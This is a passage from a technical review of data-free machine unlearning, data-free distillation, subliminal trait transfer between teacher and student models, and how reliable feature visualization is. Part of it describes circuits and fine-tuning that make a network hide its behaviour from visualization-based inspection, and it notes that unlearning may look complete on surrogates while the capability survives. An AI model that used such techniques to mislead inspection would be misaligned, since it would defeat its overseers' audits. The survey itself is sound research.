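Some index values make little sense. GKT scored 211 with LeNet and 212 with ResNet9 on CIFAR-10, and 143 with ResNet9 on SVHN. Chundawat and colleagues explain that the retrained reference reached the target within one epoch, which made the denominator tiny. But the students still needed far longer than a network that had never seen the class, and they also had the worst retain accuracy. A damaged network learns everything slowly, including the forgotten class, so a high index can result from damage as easily as from thorough removal.

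The index can also look ideal when a method has failed to forget. Min-Max on LeNet and MNIST got an index of exactly 1, the ideal value, but still had 99.37% accuracy on the class it should have forgotten. Presumably both models reached the target almost immediately, the retrained model because zeros are easy to learn and the Min-Max model because it had never forgotten them. The index is useful only alongside both accuracies, and only when the retrained model takes a reasonable number of steps to relearn the class.

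### What gets through the filter, and what does not

Zhang and colleagues tested a looser filter, which discards only images that the teacher classifies as trucks, rather than every image with a truck probability above 0.01. The student still learned the forgotten class. Averaged over all ten choices of class, its forget accuracy with AllCNN was 65.67% on CIFAR-10 and 90.33% on SVHN.

The student learned to recognize trucks without training on any image that the teacher classified as a truck. It learned from the small truck probabilities the teacher assigned to synthetic cars and ships. A capability can therefore pass to the student through images nominally of other classes, even after the obvious examples are removed.

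GKT's strict filter blocks this route but discards too many images. The generator produces a growing share of forgotten-class images, and the filter rejects these along with images of retained classes that resemble them. Zhang and colleagues call this over-filtering. When they removed ten related classes from the 100 in CIFAR-100, only 101 of the 256 images in a batch reached the student.

Their Inhibited Synthetic PostFilter (ISPF) makes two changes. The first reverses the sign of the forgotten class's term in the generator's loss, so that the generator is rewarded for disagreement about retained classes and penalized for disagreement about trucks. The second drops the filter and edits the teacher's answers. If t is the teacher's list of ten raw scores, and trucks are class f, the student's target becomes

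t̂_f = min(t), and t̂_k = t_k + (t_f − min(t))/9 for every other class k.

Suppose the teacher gives an image a score of 9 for truck, and the lowest score for any class is −1. The method lowers the truck score to −1 and raises each of the other nine scores by 10/9. Probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the nine classes keep their relative odds. If the image looked mostly like a truck and a little like a car, the student now learns to label it "car".

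With AllCNN on CIFAR-10, ISPF had 86.02% accuracy on the retained classes, compared with 57.62% for GKT under the same conditions, and both had 0% on the forgotten class. When ten unrelated CIFAR-100 classes were forgotten, accuracy on the retained classes was 62.58% for ISPF and 49.86% for GKT. Most of the remaining loss in accuracy comes from copying the teacher model without the original data. A student that copied all ten CIFAR-10 classes, without forgetting any, reached 84.85%, compared with its teacher's 90.91%.

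The relearning results are mixed. The index was 0.89 for AllCNN on CIFAR-10 but 0.28 for ResNet-18, so the ResNet-18 student relearned the class in roughly a quarter of the usual time. GKT's ResNet-18 student scored 0.51, with far lower retain accuracy. The edited answers, which let truck-like images into training, don't seem to explain the low index, because a version with the strict filter and the new generator loss scored even lower, at 0.22. Students that copy the teacher better may also pick up more of its useful features, some of which also help to recognize the forgotten class.

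GKT itself has not held up well in other hands. The later papers that reran it on CIFAR-10 mostly found retain accuracy far below the original 81.97%:

| Who ran GKT on CIFAR-10 | Network | Retain accuracy before | Retain accuracy after | Forget accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chundawat and colleagues | AllCNN | 84.05% | 81.97% | 0% |
| Chundawat and colleagues | ResNet9 | 84.83% | 56.83% | 0% |
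| Zhang and colleagues | AllCNN | 90.91% | 57.62% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 92.02% | 58.11% | 0% |
| Song and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 90.23% | 55.23% | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Vision transformer | 83.80% | 74.67% | 9.83% |

These runs differ in more than the network. Zhang and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs and used a newer generator that also matches batch-normalization statistics. When they switched to the kind of generator in the original GKT, GKT's retain accuracy on SVHN with AllCNN was 20.49%, whereas Chundawat and colleagues had reported 92.43%. Choosing the best checkpoint with real data may explain part of the gap. Researchers proposing a rival method also have some incentive not to tune a baseline very hard.

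Distillation is slow too. Song and colleagues found that GKT took 14,761 seconds to forget one CIFAR-10 class, compared with 10,816 for retraining and 27 for UNSIR. GKT would be worth running only when retraining is impossible.

### Editing the original weights again

Because of this drawback, most of the newer methods go back to in-place unlearning. Wang and colleagues update the original classifier using only samples from their energy-guided synthesis. To avoid severely damaging the retained classes, as Min-Max had, their method refines how those classes are distributed in the network's internal features and looks for updates that reduce the conflict between forgetting and keeping. They report better results than earlier methods on three benchmarks, with less computation than distillation.

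The objective that Song and colleagues write down raises the loss on synthetic trucks, but the procedure they actually run is closer to Min-Max: it takes images that the original classifier considers very unlike trucks, labels them "truck" and lowers the loss on them. A generator makes these images by minimizing

λ/L_max + (1 − λ)·L_min.

L_max is the original classifier's loss on the generated images when they are labeled "truck". L_min is the loss on the real retained photographs after a trial update with those images. The generator therefore learns to produce images to which the original classifier assigns a low probability of being trucks, but which do little harm to performance on the other classes. The classifier then trains on these images and the retained photographs at a high learning rate, and afterwards on the retained photographs alone at a lower one.

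With 5% of the data and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the newer method got 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 86.35% on the others. UNSIR got 0% and 84.00%, so the two methods differ little in accuracy. But in a two-dimensional map of the network's features, UNSIR left the forgotten class as an intact cluster, while the newer method scattered it. This is weak evidence at best, since a class that looks scattered in two dimensions may still be easy to separate in the full feature space.

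Song and colleagues ran the two training phases with 10% of the retained photographs and no synthetic images, a control experiment that deserves more attention than they give it. Forget accuracy still fell from over 85% in the original model to 11.30%, and to 5.68% with the high learning rate in both phases.

*DISCERN* points to a reason why training on only the other nine classes suppresses the tenth. When a classifier trains on a car, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the truck score is p_f, the probability the classifier currently gives to "truck". This is always positive, so each step lowers the truck score a little. Normal training also includes real trucks, which raise the score again, but training on the other nine classes leaves them out.

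The synthetic images reduced forget accuracy from 11.30% to 0% and raised retain accuracy from 77.16% to 87.54%. But most of the forgetting happened without them, so a paper that reports only the final 0% overstates how much its synthetic images contributed.

The synthetic-embedding method of Dehghani Tafti and colleagues trains on random vectors, which resemble real data less than the inputs used by the other methods. They prove that minimizing the forget loss shifts the expected scores toward forgetting, whatever the exact distribution of the vectors, as long as the loss and the vectors meet certain conditions. They tested four networks, two of them transformers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), and found that existing unlearning methods lost little of their effectiveness when run on such vectors.

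Zero accuracy on the forgotten class is probably easy to reach. An update that uses only embeddings leaves the feature extractor unchanged, so the zero accuracy comes from the head alone. Dehghani and colleagues' relearning audit uses the remaining features to rebuild a forgotten class without real data.

### Real data in training and tuning

Some "zero-shot" and "source-free" methods do use real trucks. Chen and colleagues protect the other nine classes with altered truck photographs that the classifier takes for something else. They pass these altered copies through the network and record the activations at every layer. A matrix factorization then finds the directions S in which those activations mostly vary, and each layer's weights W change by

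W ← W − η·P·∇_W ℓ, with P = I − S·Sᵀ,

where ℓ is the forget loss and η is the step size. The projection P removes from the update everything that lies along S. If the altered trucks activate a layer in the same directions as real cars and ships do, the update leaves the layer's response to cars and ships almost unchanged.

On SVHN, forgetting by random labels alone reduced retain accuracy from 95.52% to 80.41%. With the projection it was 95.01%, and with a projection onto randomly chosen directions it was 59.08%. The full method also optimizes the labels it gives to the truck photographs, so that training on them helps the other classes. On CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, retain accuracy rose from 83.80% to 85.47% and forget accuracy fell from 63.97% to 1.40%. The result held even when only 52% of the altered images fooled the classifier, so the surrogates need not be good. This is fair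 evidence about whether crude surrogates can protect a retain set, but not about whether they can replace a forget set.

*DISCERN* also uses real images to forget, with 80% of the forget set for the update and 20% for validation. *SCOPE* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls its setting source-free and uses the forget data. It proves that any fixed projection that deletes a class from the features must do some harm to the retained classes, because the classes share feature directions. *SCOPE* therefore uses a gate that suppresses the truck directions mainly on inputs that the model's frozen head classifies as trucks. This protects the other classes, but the gate depends on the system still recognizing trucks.

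For the methods with CIFAR-10 scores, the table lists the data used in the update separately from the data that influenced the settings. The methods were tested on different networks, so the scores only show how each model changed.

| Method | Real data in the update | Real data behind the settings | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Max | None | Number of rounds chosen for the best result | 84.05% → 20.48% | 5.11% |
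| GKT | None | Checkpoint chosen on real forgotten and retained images | 84.05% → 81.97% | 0% |
| ISPF | None | Schedule adapted from earlier distillation work on real benchmarks | 90.91% → 86.02% | 0% |
| Song and colleagues | 5% of the retained images | Learning rates compared on real forgotten and retained images | 90.23% → 86.35% | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues | The whole forget set | Number of surrogates checked against real test images | 83.80% → 85.47% | 1.40% |

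The results of Song and colleagues' method depend heavily on the learning rate. Using the low rate in both phases left 33.15% accuracy on the forgotten class. Using the high rate in both reduced that to 0%, but accuracy on the retained classes was only 58.66%. The combination that worked lies between these two, and an owner with no photographs of trucks would have trouble telling that the low rate had failed.

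## What does data-free distillation show about surrogate inputs?

A forgetting score depends on both the synthetic inputs and the update that uses them, so a bad score doesn't show which one failed. Data-free distillation tests the inputs more directly. It works like filtered distillation, except that the student is supposed to learn every class.

The student usually starts from random weights and trains only on synthetic inputs, so it has no other source of knowledge about trucks. If it recognizes real trucks about as well as the teacher does, the synthetic inputs must have been enough to convey that ability. A low score is harder to interpret, since the inputs may be poor or too few, or the student may have trained badly.

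### How close students get to their teachers

Yin and colleagues used this test in 2019 to compare several kinds of synthetic image. Their teacher, a ResNet-34, scored 95.42% on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 student trained on images optimized only for the class label scored 13.61%, where guessing gives 10%. Adding the pixel penalties raised this to 29.98%. Matching the stored batch-normalization statistics raised it to 91.43%, and favouring images on which teacher and student disagreed raised it to 93.26%. The optimizer fits all four kinds of image to the teacher's labels, so if the teacher confidently classifies an image as a truck, that is poor evidence that a student can learn anything about trucks from it.

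Later methods have almost closed the remaining gap on small images. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Close Shortcut Wins Long*, train a generator and mix the frequency components of its internal features between classes, so that the generator can't rely on a few easy patterns. The table compares their results with those of a student of the same design trained on real photographs.

| Dataset | Classes | Image size | Teacher → student | Teacher | Student, real images | Student, synthetic images |
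|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 95.70% | 95.20% | 95.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32 | ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 77.94% | 77.10% | 77.70% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64 | ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 66.44% | 64.87% | 64.43% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 224 × 224 | ResNet-50 → ResNet-50 | 75.45% | 75.45% | 69.34% |

On both CIFAR datasets, the student trained on synthetic images did slightly better than the one trained on real photographs, probably because it also learned from the teacher's output probabilities.

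The student seems to have learned more than its teacher's answers, because the features it learned from synthetic images were also useful on a quite different task. Lyu and colleagues used their CIFAR-100 networks as the basis for a system that outlines objects in photographs of rooms. The data-free student reached an overlap score of 41.73, compared with 45.52 for its teacher and 34.21 for a student trained on real CIFAR-100 photographs.

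The images behind these results do not look natural. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the usual measure of how far images are from real ones, and lower is closer. The Lyu images for CIFAR-10 had an FID of 288 when the teacher was a VGG-11, while good image generators score in the single digits on this dataset. The system behind the room test produced similarly strange images. Halfway through training, the generator's birds and frogs were fairly clear, but other classes were still abstract noise. A lower FID also did not reliably mean a better student. One version of the method had a worse FID than the rival method NAYER (352 against 318) but produced a slightly more accurate student.

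Synthetic images evidently don't need to closely resemble photographs, at least as measured by FID, for distillation on small images with ten or a hundred classes. This casts doubt on a common assumption in the field. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026), for example, states that the synthetic distribution "should closely approximate" the original one.

### Where the gap grows

ImageNet is harder, and progress on it has been slow. Yin and colleagues had already trained a student to 73.8% accuracy in 2019, using 140,000 synthetic images and a teacher that scored 77.26%. The same images gave only 68.0% with a shorter training schedule, so part of the gap between student and teacher in any of these papers may come from how long the student trained.

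ImageNet has both more classes and larger images than CIFAR-10, and the table can't separate their effects. *PRISM* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on subsets of ImageNet with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. With 10 classes, a ResNet-18 student scored 92.8% when trained on NAYER's images and 92.5% when trained on real photographs. Large images alone are therefore not a major obstacle. With more classes, NAYER's images did worse than real photographs, scoring 72.1% against 83.4% with 100 classes and 38.6% against 69.7% with 1,000.

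The number of images per class matters too. He and colleagues used about 1,000 synthetic images per class for the ten-class subset, 1,300 for the 100-class one and only 140 for full ImageNet. A shortage of images can't explain the gap at 100 classes, but it probably explains part of the much larger gap at 1,000. Lyu and colleagues list 68.92% for NAYER on ImageNet, thirty points higher, with a ResNet-50 as both teacher and student. Anyone quoting a figure for data-free distillation on ImageNet should specify the setup.

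Accuracy usually also drops when the student's architecture differs from the teacher's. On the 100-class subset, students trained on NAYER's images scored below their counterparts trained on real photographs, by 11.3 points for ResNet-18 and 14.3 points for MobileNetV2. In Lyu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, a ResNet-18 student of a VGG-11 teacher reached 72.16%, slightly above its teacher's 71.32% but well below the 77.10% it reaches with real photographs. A student can learn little about CIFAR-100 beyond what its teacher has learned, so a weak teacher limits the student's accuracy whatever the inputs look like.

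*PRISM* also measures the precision and recall of synthetic images in a network's feature space. Precision is the share of synthetic images that fall within the region of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region of synthetic ones. On the 100-class subset, NAYER's images had a precision of 96.7% but a recall of 51.2%, so nearly all of them resembled real images in feature space, but about half of the real images had no synthetic counterpart. *PRISM*'s images had lower precision (81.6%) and higher recall (66.0%), and they produced a much better student, which scored 83.5%. However, they come from Stable Diffusion, a ready-made image generator that brings in outside knowledge.

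### Correcting for distribution shift

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *De-confounded Data-free Knowledge Distillation for Handling Distribution Shifts*, blame the gap on the synthetic images having lower quality and different class proportions than the original data. For example, a teacher that is unsure about cats gives the generator little guidance about them, so it produces too few good cat images. If the method then forces the classes into balance, it makes up the shortfall with ambiguous images.

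Their correction, KDCI, leaves the images as they are. It runs the whole synthetic set through a trained network, which can be the teacher, and sorts the resulting outputs into N clusters. Each cluster has a centre z_i and a share P(z_i) of the images. While the student trains, the method adds a correction to its predictions,

F = Σ_i λ_i · z_i · P(z_i),

where the weights λ_i depend on the student's current prediction. The distillation loss then compares the teacher's output with this corrected prediction. The idea is that the added term absorbs the peculiarities of the synthetic set, so that the student's own weights don't have to.

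Wang and colleagues combined KDCI with six existing methods and report gains in almost all settings. The largest was 15.54 percentage points, for DeepInversion on CIFAR-100. Since the correction adds no new images, the uncorrected student must have been missing information already available to it. This supports using surrogate inputs, though the 15.54-point gain is the best case and was measured against a fairly weak baseline.

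Some of the gap also comes from using too few synthetic images. In *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2026), about 10,000 synthetic images were enough for good results on digits, but students on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet were still improving at around 100,000.

### Noise that teaches digits

The 13.61% that Yin and colleagues got from label-optimized noise suggests that such inputs are nearly useless, but a 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues suggests otherwise. They introduced the term subliminal learning for cases in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to that trait. In their best-known example, a language model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences written by a teacher that loved owls. They also ran a simpler version with handwritten digits, which Kitkana and Arora repeated with 100 random seeds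 in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026).

A teacher network and a student network started from the same random weights. Each had ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on real handwritten digits with a loss that ignored the extra outputs. The student then trained on 60,000 images of random noise to match only the teacher's three extra outputs. Its training used no digit images, labels or teacher class scores. On real handwritten digits, the student averaged 55.28% accuracy, with individual runs between 26% and 76%.

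Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this effect. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a compact version. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after training. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the matched outputs with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀ over all the inputs in use. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. One gradient step on the squared difference therefore moves the student by

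δ = η · JᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own displacement is

Δᵀδ = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step points partly along the direction in which the teacher moved, unless JΔ is zero, meaning that the teacher's change does not affect the matched outputs. If the teacher's displacement was itself a small gradient step on digits, moving along it also reduces the student's error on digits, whether or not the inputs look like digits.

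The theorem applies only if the teacher and student started from the same or nearly the same weights, and the teacher has stayed close enough to them for the first-order approximation to hold. It also covers only a single small gradient step by the student, since J changes as the weights do. Zhang and Chen found that as the teacher moved further from its starting weights, students first improved, because there was more to copy, and then got worse.

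Real training takes many steps, so Kitkana and Arora checked what happens after the first. The distillation gradient was almost perpendicular to the gradient for learning digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive on 78% of steps and the small effects accumulated. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping component from each update, accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%, which is chance.

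Shared starting weights make a large difference in small networks. In a similar experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the student scored 75.16% with the teacher's starting weights and 9.52% with different ones. The extra outputs are arbitrary mixtures of hidden features, so a student learns from matching them only if its features started out the same as the teacher's. The student also learned more from random noise than from real digit images, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise activating a wider range of the network's features.

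This helps reconcile the two results on noise. The CIFAR-10 student had its own random weights and learned almost nothing from noise, while the digit student had its teacher's starting weights and learned a good deal. How much a network can learn from unnatural inputs depends on the network being trained. The datasets and matched outputs also differed, so the comparison is loose. Still, in-place unlearning updates the same network that produced the surrogates, so they may affect it more than an independent student's poor score would lead us to expect.

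Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small Pythia language models a preference for an animal and trained student models on number sequences they wrote. The preference passed to students even when their starting weights and training data differed from the teacher's, but it was usually far weaker than when teacher and student came from the same model. Among runs that beat every control, the median increase in the preference was 35.3 percentage points for pairs from the same model and 0.8 for pairs that differed in both starting weights and the order of the training data. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

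Capabilities, like simple preferences, can pass from a teacher model to a student through unrelated text. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher language model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. They then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's probabilities for 260,000 unrelated texts, with all digits filtered out. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear fit. When the student trained on the words the teacher chose instead of the probabilities, it explained none of the variation.

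### From copying to forgetting

Data-free distillation shows that surrogate trucks, together with the teacher's outputs on them, contain enough information to teach a student to recognize trucks. It does not show that unlearning on those surrogates will remove the ability. Li and colleagues make the same distinction about subliminal learning, where information in the outputs is insufficient unless the resulting update also aligns with the weights that matter for the task.

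The two procedures differ greatly in scale. Yin and colleagues trained their ImageNet student on 140,000 images, with a thousand probabilities as the target for each. Zhang and Chen's noise experiments used 102,400 inputs with six outputs for each, giving the student 614,400 numbers to match. Min-Max uses only 256 noise images per class, each with a single label. *Beyond Owls* suggests that losing the full probabilities could matter as much as losing inputs, at least for a skill the student doesn't already have.

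*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) has a theorem that shows why the number of inputs matters in the simplest case. If a one-layer linear classifier with weights w₀ trains to match a teacher with weights w*, it ends at

w₀ + P_X(w* − w₀),

where P_X is the projection onto the directions spanned by the training inputs. The student never learns the rest of the difference. A linear classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs has 3,072 weights per class, so a batch of 256 noise images could change them in at most 256 independent directions. Deep networks have no such simple limit, but a small set of surrogates can leave a lot of a deep network's behaviour on real trucks unconstrained as well.

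Good behaviour on the surrogates is also weak evidence of any change on real inputs. Kitkana and Arora's intervention shows this most clearly. Students trained with and without it matched the teacher equally well on noise, and their loss curves looked the same, yet one group could classify more than half of real digits while the other did no better than guessing. Min-Max seems to have failed in a similar way on LeNet, which learned the noise but still recognized real zeros.

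Using many natural inputs doesn't prevent this either. Zhang and Chen trained a network on handwritten digits and photographs of clothing, then taught a copy of it to confuse trousers with sandals. Student networks started with the original network's weights and learned to match the copy's ten digit outputs on 5,000 real digits. A narrow, fully connected student picked up about 41% of the confusion, wider ones picked up less, and small convolutional networks picked up almost none. Even with shared starting weights and 50,000 output values to match, training can leave a behaviour largely unchanged if the inputs and outputs used barely involve it.

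Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem for unlearning than for distillation. If synthetic images cover only half of the real ones, as NAYER's did, a student can still do fairly well by generalizing from that half. In unlearning, the capability may survive on the half that the surrogates miss. An owner removing a dangerous ability would care most about those missed cases, which average accuracy hardly reflects.

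The subliminal-learning theorem seems more promising because it shows that noise can move a network in a useful direction. To use it for unlearning, the owner would need a reference model retrained without trucks. If that model were close to the original in weight space, training the original to match its outputs on noise would move the original towards it, at least for the first step. But the owner doesn't have the retrained model. A rule such as "don't answer truck on this noise" replaces that model's outputs with a guess, and the theorem gives no guarantee for guessed outputs.

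Distillation results give good support for using surrogates as a retain set, because a retain set is meant to preserve a function the network already has. Yin and colleagues removed a fifth of the filters from an ImageNet classifier, which cut its accuracy from 76.1% to 16.6%. Further training on synthetic images restored it to 73.3%, compared with 74.9% for 100,000 real photographs. The quality of the inputs mattered more when less of the original function survived. When they removed half the filters, synthetic images restored accuracy to only 60.7%, compared with 69.8% for real ones.

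Yin and colleagues also taught an ImageNet classifier 200 new bird species, using 250 synthetic images per old class to preserve what it had already learned. Its accuracy on ImageNet afterwards was 65.54%, compared with 68.09% when real images were used instead and 53.98% for an earlier method that used no old images. They suspect that synthetic images protect old classes less well when the new classes resemble them. If so, when the owner makes a classifier forget trucks, its accuracy on cars would be most at risk.

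Filtered distillation has the most direct support because its student, like the student in data-free distillation, must learn every ability from the surrogate inputs. Methods such as GKT start the student from random weights, which makes subliminal transfer less likely. Starting from the teacher's weights would save time, but the student would begin with the truck capability.

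## Does a network process synthesized inputs the way it processes natural ones?

In-place unlearning changes weights inside the original classifier. If the goal is to remove its ability to recognize trucks, the surrogate truck images should activate roughly the same units as real ones. Otherwise the update may mostly change units that real truck images barely activate. Accuracy doesn't measure this overlap, because two inputs can activate different units and still get the same label.

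Feature visualization provides a more direct test. Like the simplest surrogate methods, it optimizes an input for a chosen output, and interpretability researchers have compared how networks process the resulting images and photographs, layer by layer. Most of them used the method of Olah and colleagues, which builds the image from waves and, at every step, slightly shifts, rotates and rescales it. Such images are probably somewhat more natural than noise optimized only for a label, so networks may process the crudest surrogates less like photographs than these results suggest.

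### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, ran the comparison on Inception-V1, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each class's output unit, and recorded the activations in every layer. To compare two inputs in a layer, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when the same units are the most active for both. They then rescaled the result against two baselines:

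similarity = (ρ_vis − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff).

Here ρ_vis is the average correlation between photographs of a class and visualizations of that class, ρ_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and ρ_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. A cat visualization scores 1 if it resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

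The visualizations' similarity scores stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

The early layers respond to edges and textures, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization could activate them differently than photographs do. The low similarity scores in the middle layers matter more, since units there respond to parts of objects. The rise in similarity near the end is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The optimizer was pushing the image towards a high class score, so the layers just before that score had to agree to some extent, even if their activations arose in different ways.

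Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other sets of photographs to check whether any unfamiliar image would produce low similarity. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard models score 10 to 15 points lower on it. NINCO contains only objects that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. In both sets, pairs of photographs from the same class still had much higher similarity than pairs of a visualization and a photograph, except in the last few layers, so an ordinary change of dataset doesn't explain the result.

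The experiment covers one architecture, ten classes and one visualization method. A visualization could also pass the check and still mislead people about what a unit detects. For example, if a unit responds only to grass, a realistic visualization of a cow on grass could pass.

### Separating the two responses on purpose

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which photographs and synthesized images take entirely separate routes. Their "fooling circuit" adds a few units to a trained classifier. Suppose D is a unit that responds to donuts and F one that responds to feathers. A small extra network E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesized image. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

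B = ReLU(D − k·E),
C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E)),
A = B + C,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. On a photograph, B is zero and A equals F, so A responds to feathers. On a synthesized image, C is zero and A equals D. Anyone who visualizes A therefore gets a donut, although A ignores donuts in photographs.

"Don't trust your eyes: on the (un)reliability of feature visualizations" describes a circuit that makes a unit respond normally to photographs but differently to synthesized images. Adding one to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 allowed the visualizations to show any chosen image, including the Mona Lisa, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. The loss came from mistakes by the classifier that told photographs from synthesized images. It had only six convolutional layers and a final linear layer, and was correct 99.49% of the time.

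A second trick needs no such detector. Visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay inactive below that level. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 visualizations became nearly identical, and accuracy did not change.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce these circuits, but they prove that a network's behaviour on photographs does little to constrain its behaviour on optimized inputs. If an owner tried to make such a network forget feathers by synthesizing images from unit A, the images would show donuts. Because C is zero on those images, no gradient would reach the feather detector through A, and the network would still recognize real feathers. E's success suggests that a small network can easily tell the two kinds of input apart, so a more realistic worry is that an unlearning update might teach the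 classifier to stop answering "truck" only when the image looks synthetic.

Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, separated the two responses from the other direction, using only fine-tuning. They started with AlexNet, another ImageNet classifier, and found the ten photographs that most strongly activated each channel in its fifth convolutional layer. They then minimized

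α·L_A + (1 − α)·L_M.

L_A is the size of the channels' responses to those photographs, L_M penalizes any change in the classifier's final outputs, and α sets the balance. Different photographs then produced the strongest responses in each channel, while accuracy fell by less than half a point. Another version was designed to make photographs of goldfish produce the strongest responses in every channel of the layer. For many channels, goldfish then made up some or all of the ten photographs with the strongest responses.

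Judging by eye, Nanfack and colleagues found that the synthesized images barely changed. One still suggested that its channel detected cats, although most of the photographs that activated the channel most strongly now showed goldfish. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can replace the photographs that most activate a channel while leaving its synthesized image nearly unchanged. It doesn't show that such images are hard to manipulate, because Nanfack and colleagues didn't try to change them.

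Both experiments give further reason to doubt the model-inversion check that Chundawat and colleagues ran with handwritten zeros, because successfully synthesizing a zero from a network doesn't show that the network still recognizes real ones.

### How little a maximum reveals about a function

Optimizing an input is an attempt to find the maximum of a function, such as the truck score. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well someone who knows the maximum can predict the function's values on other inputs. In their setting, f maps an image to a number between 0 and 1. An observer is given the images x_max and x_min, where f is highest and lowest, along with the values f_max and f_min at those points, and must predict f(x) for every other image x.

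Guessing the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, gives an error of at most half the function's range. The theorem states that no method can guarantee a smaller error for a general function. The same holds for functions that a neural network can compute.

The proof constructs two functions that the observer can't tell apart. Along the straight line from x_min to x_max, the first function stays at its minimum until halfway and then climbs to its maximum. The second climbs immediately, reaching its maximum by halfway. They agree at both ends, but at the halfway point the first is at its minimum and the second is at its maximum. Any prediction for that point must miss one of them by at least half the range. A second theorem shows that the observer can't even reliably tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

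Assuming that the function is simple helps little. Take an image with two pixels, a and b, each between 0 and 1. The functions a and 1 − b are both linear apart from a constant, which is the simplest kind of function that depends on its input. Both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first equals 1 and the second equals 0.

| What the observer knows about f | Can the observer predict f(x) exactly or approximately? | Can the observer tell if f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
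|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to fit data | No | No |
| Its rate of change never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
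| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but they don't show how often trained networks behave like the counterexamples. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open.

The theorem also concerns an observer who sees only the extremes. An unlearning algorithm has access to the weights, and its updates change how the network responds to many inputs at once, so the theorem doesn't prove that unlearning on surrogates must fail. It applies more directly to judging the result. A thorough search of the unlearned classifier that finds no image with a high truck score rules out high scores on real trucks only because the search covered them too. Practical searches find local peaks, and low scores on a few thousand optimized images leave the scores of real photographs almost unconstrained.

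### What people can predict from synthesized images

If synthesized images had nothing to do with natural ones, people couldn't use them to predict how a network responds to photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can do this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Ten participants each saw reference images for one channel of Inception-V1, either synthesized images or photographs, and then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated that channel.

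Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesized references and 92% with photographs, where guessing gives 50%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy was 65% for a synthesized image and 73% for a photograph. People familiar with neural networks did no better than others.

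The 82% is fairly strong evidence that synthesized images carry information about a network's response to photographs, but it is close to an upper limit because Borowski and colleagues chose each pair from the photographs with the highest and lowest activations. Scores are much lower in harder cases. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a test in which the photographs activated a feature strongly but were unlike its usual top examples. Participants scored 50.3% with no explanation, 55.9% with top photographs and 58.4% with images optimized from the photograph being tested.

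Geirhos and colleagues see no conflict between the 82% and their theorem, since the theorem allows a particular observer to be right about a particular network. They also found some evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. Among 84 units of Inception-V1, people did better on those whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of optimization. The rank correlation was a modest −0.36, and a second measure of linearity showed no relationship.

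The human studies and the similarity check also measure different things. Borowski and colleagues used images optimized for the channel being studied, while Geirhos and colleagues optimized images for a class and examined the layers between input and output. A surrogate truck image is like the second case, because it is usually optimized only for the network's output.

### Better priors and newer networks

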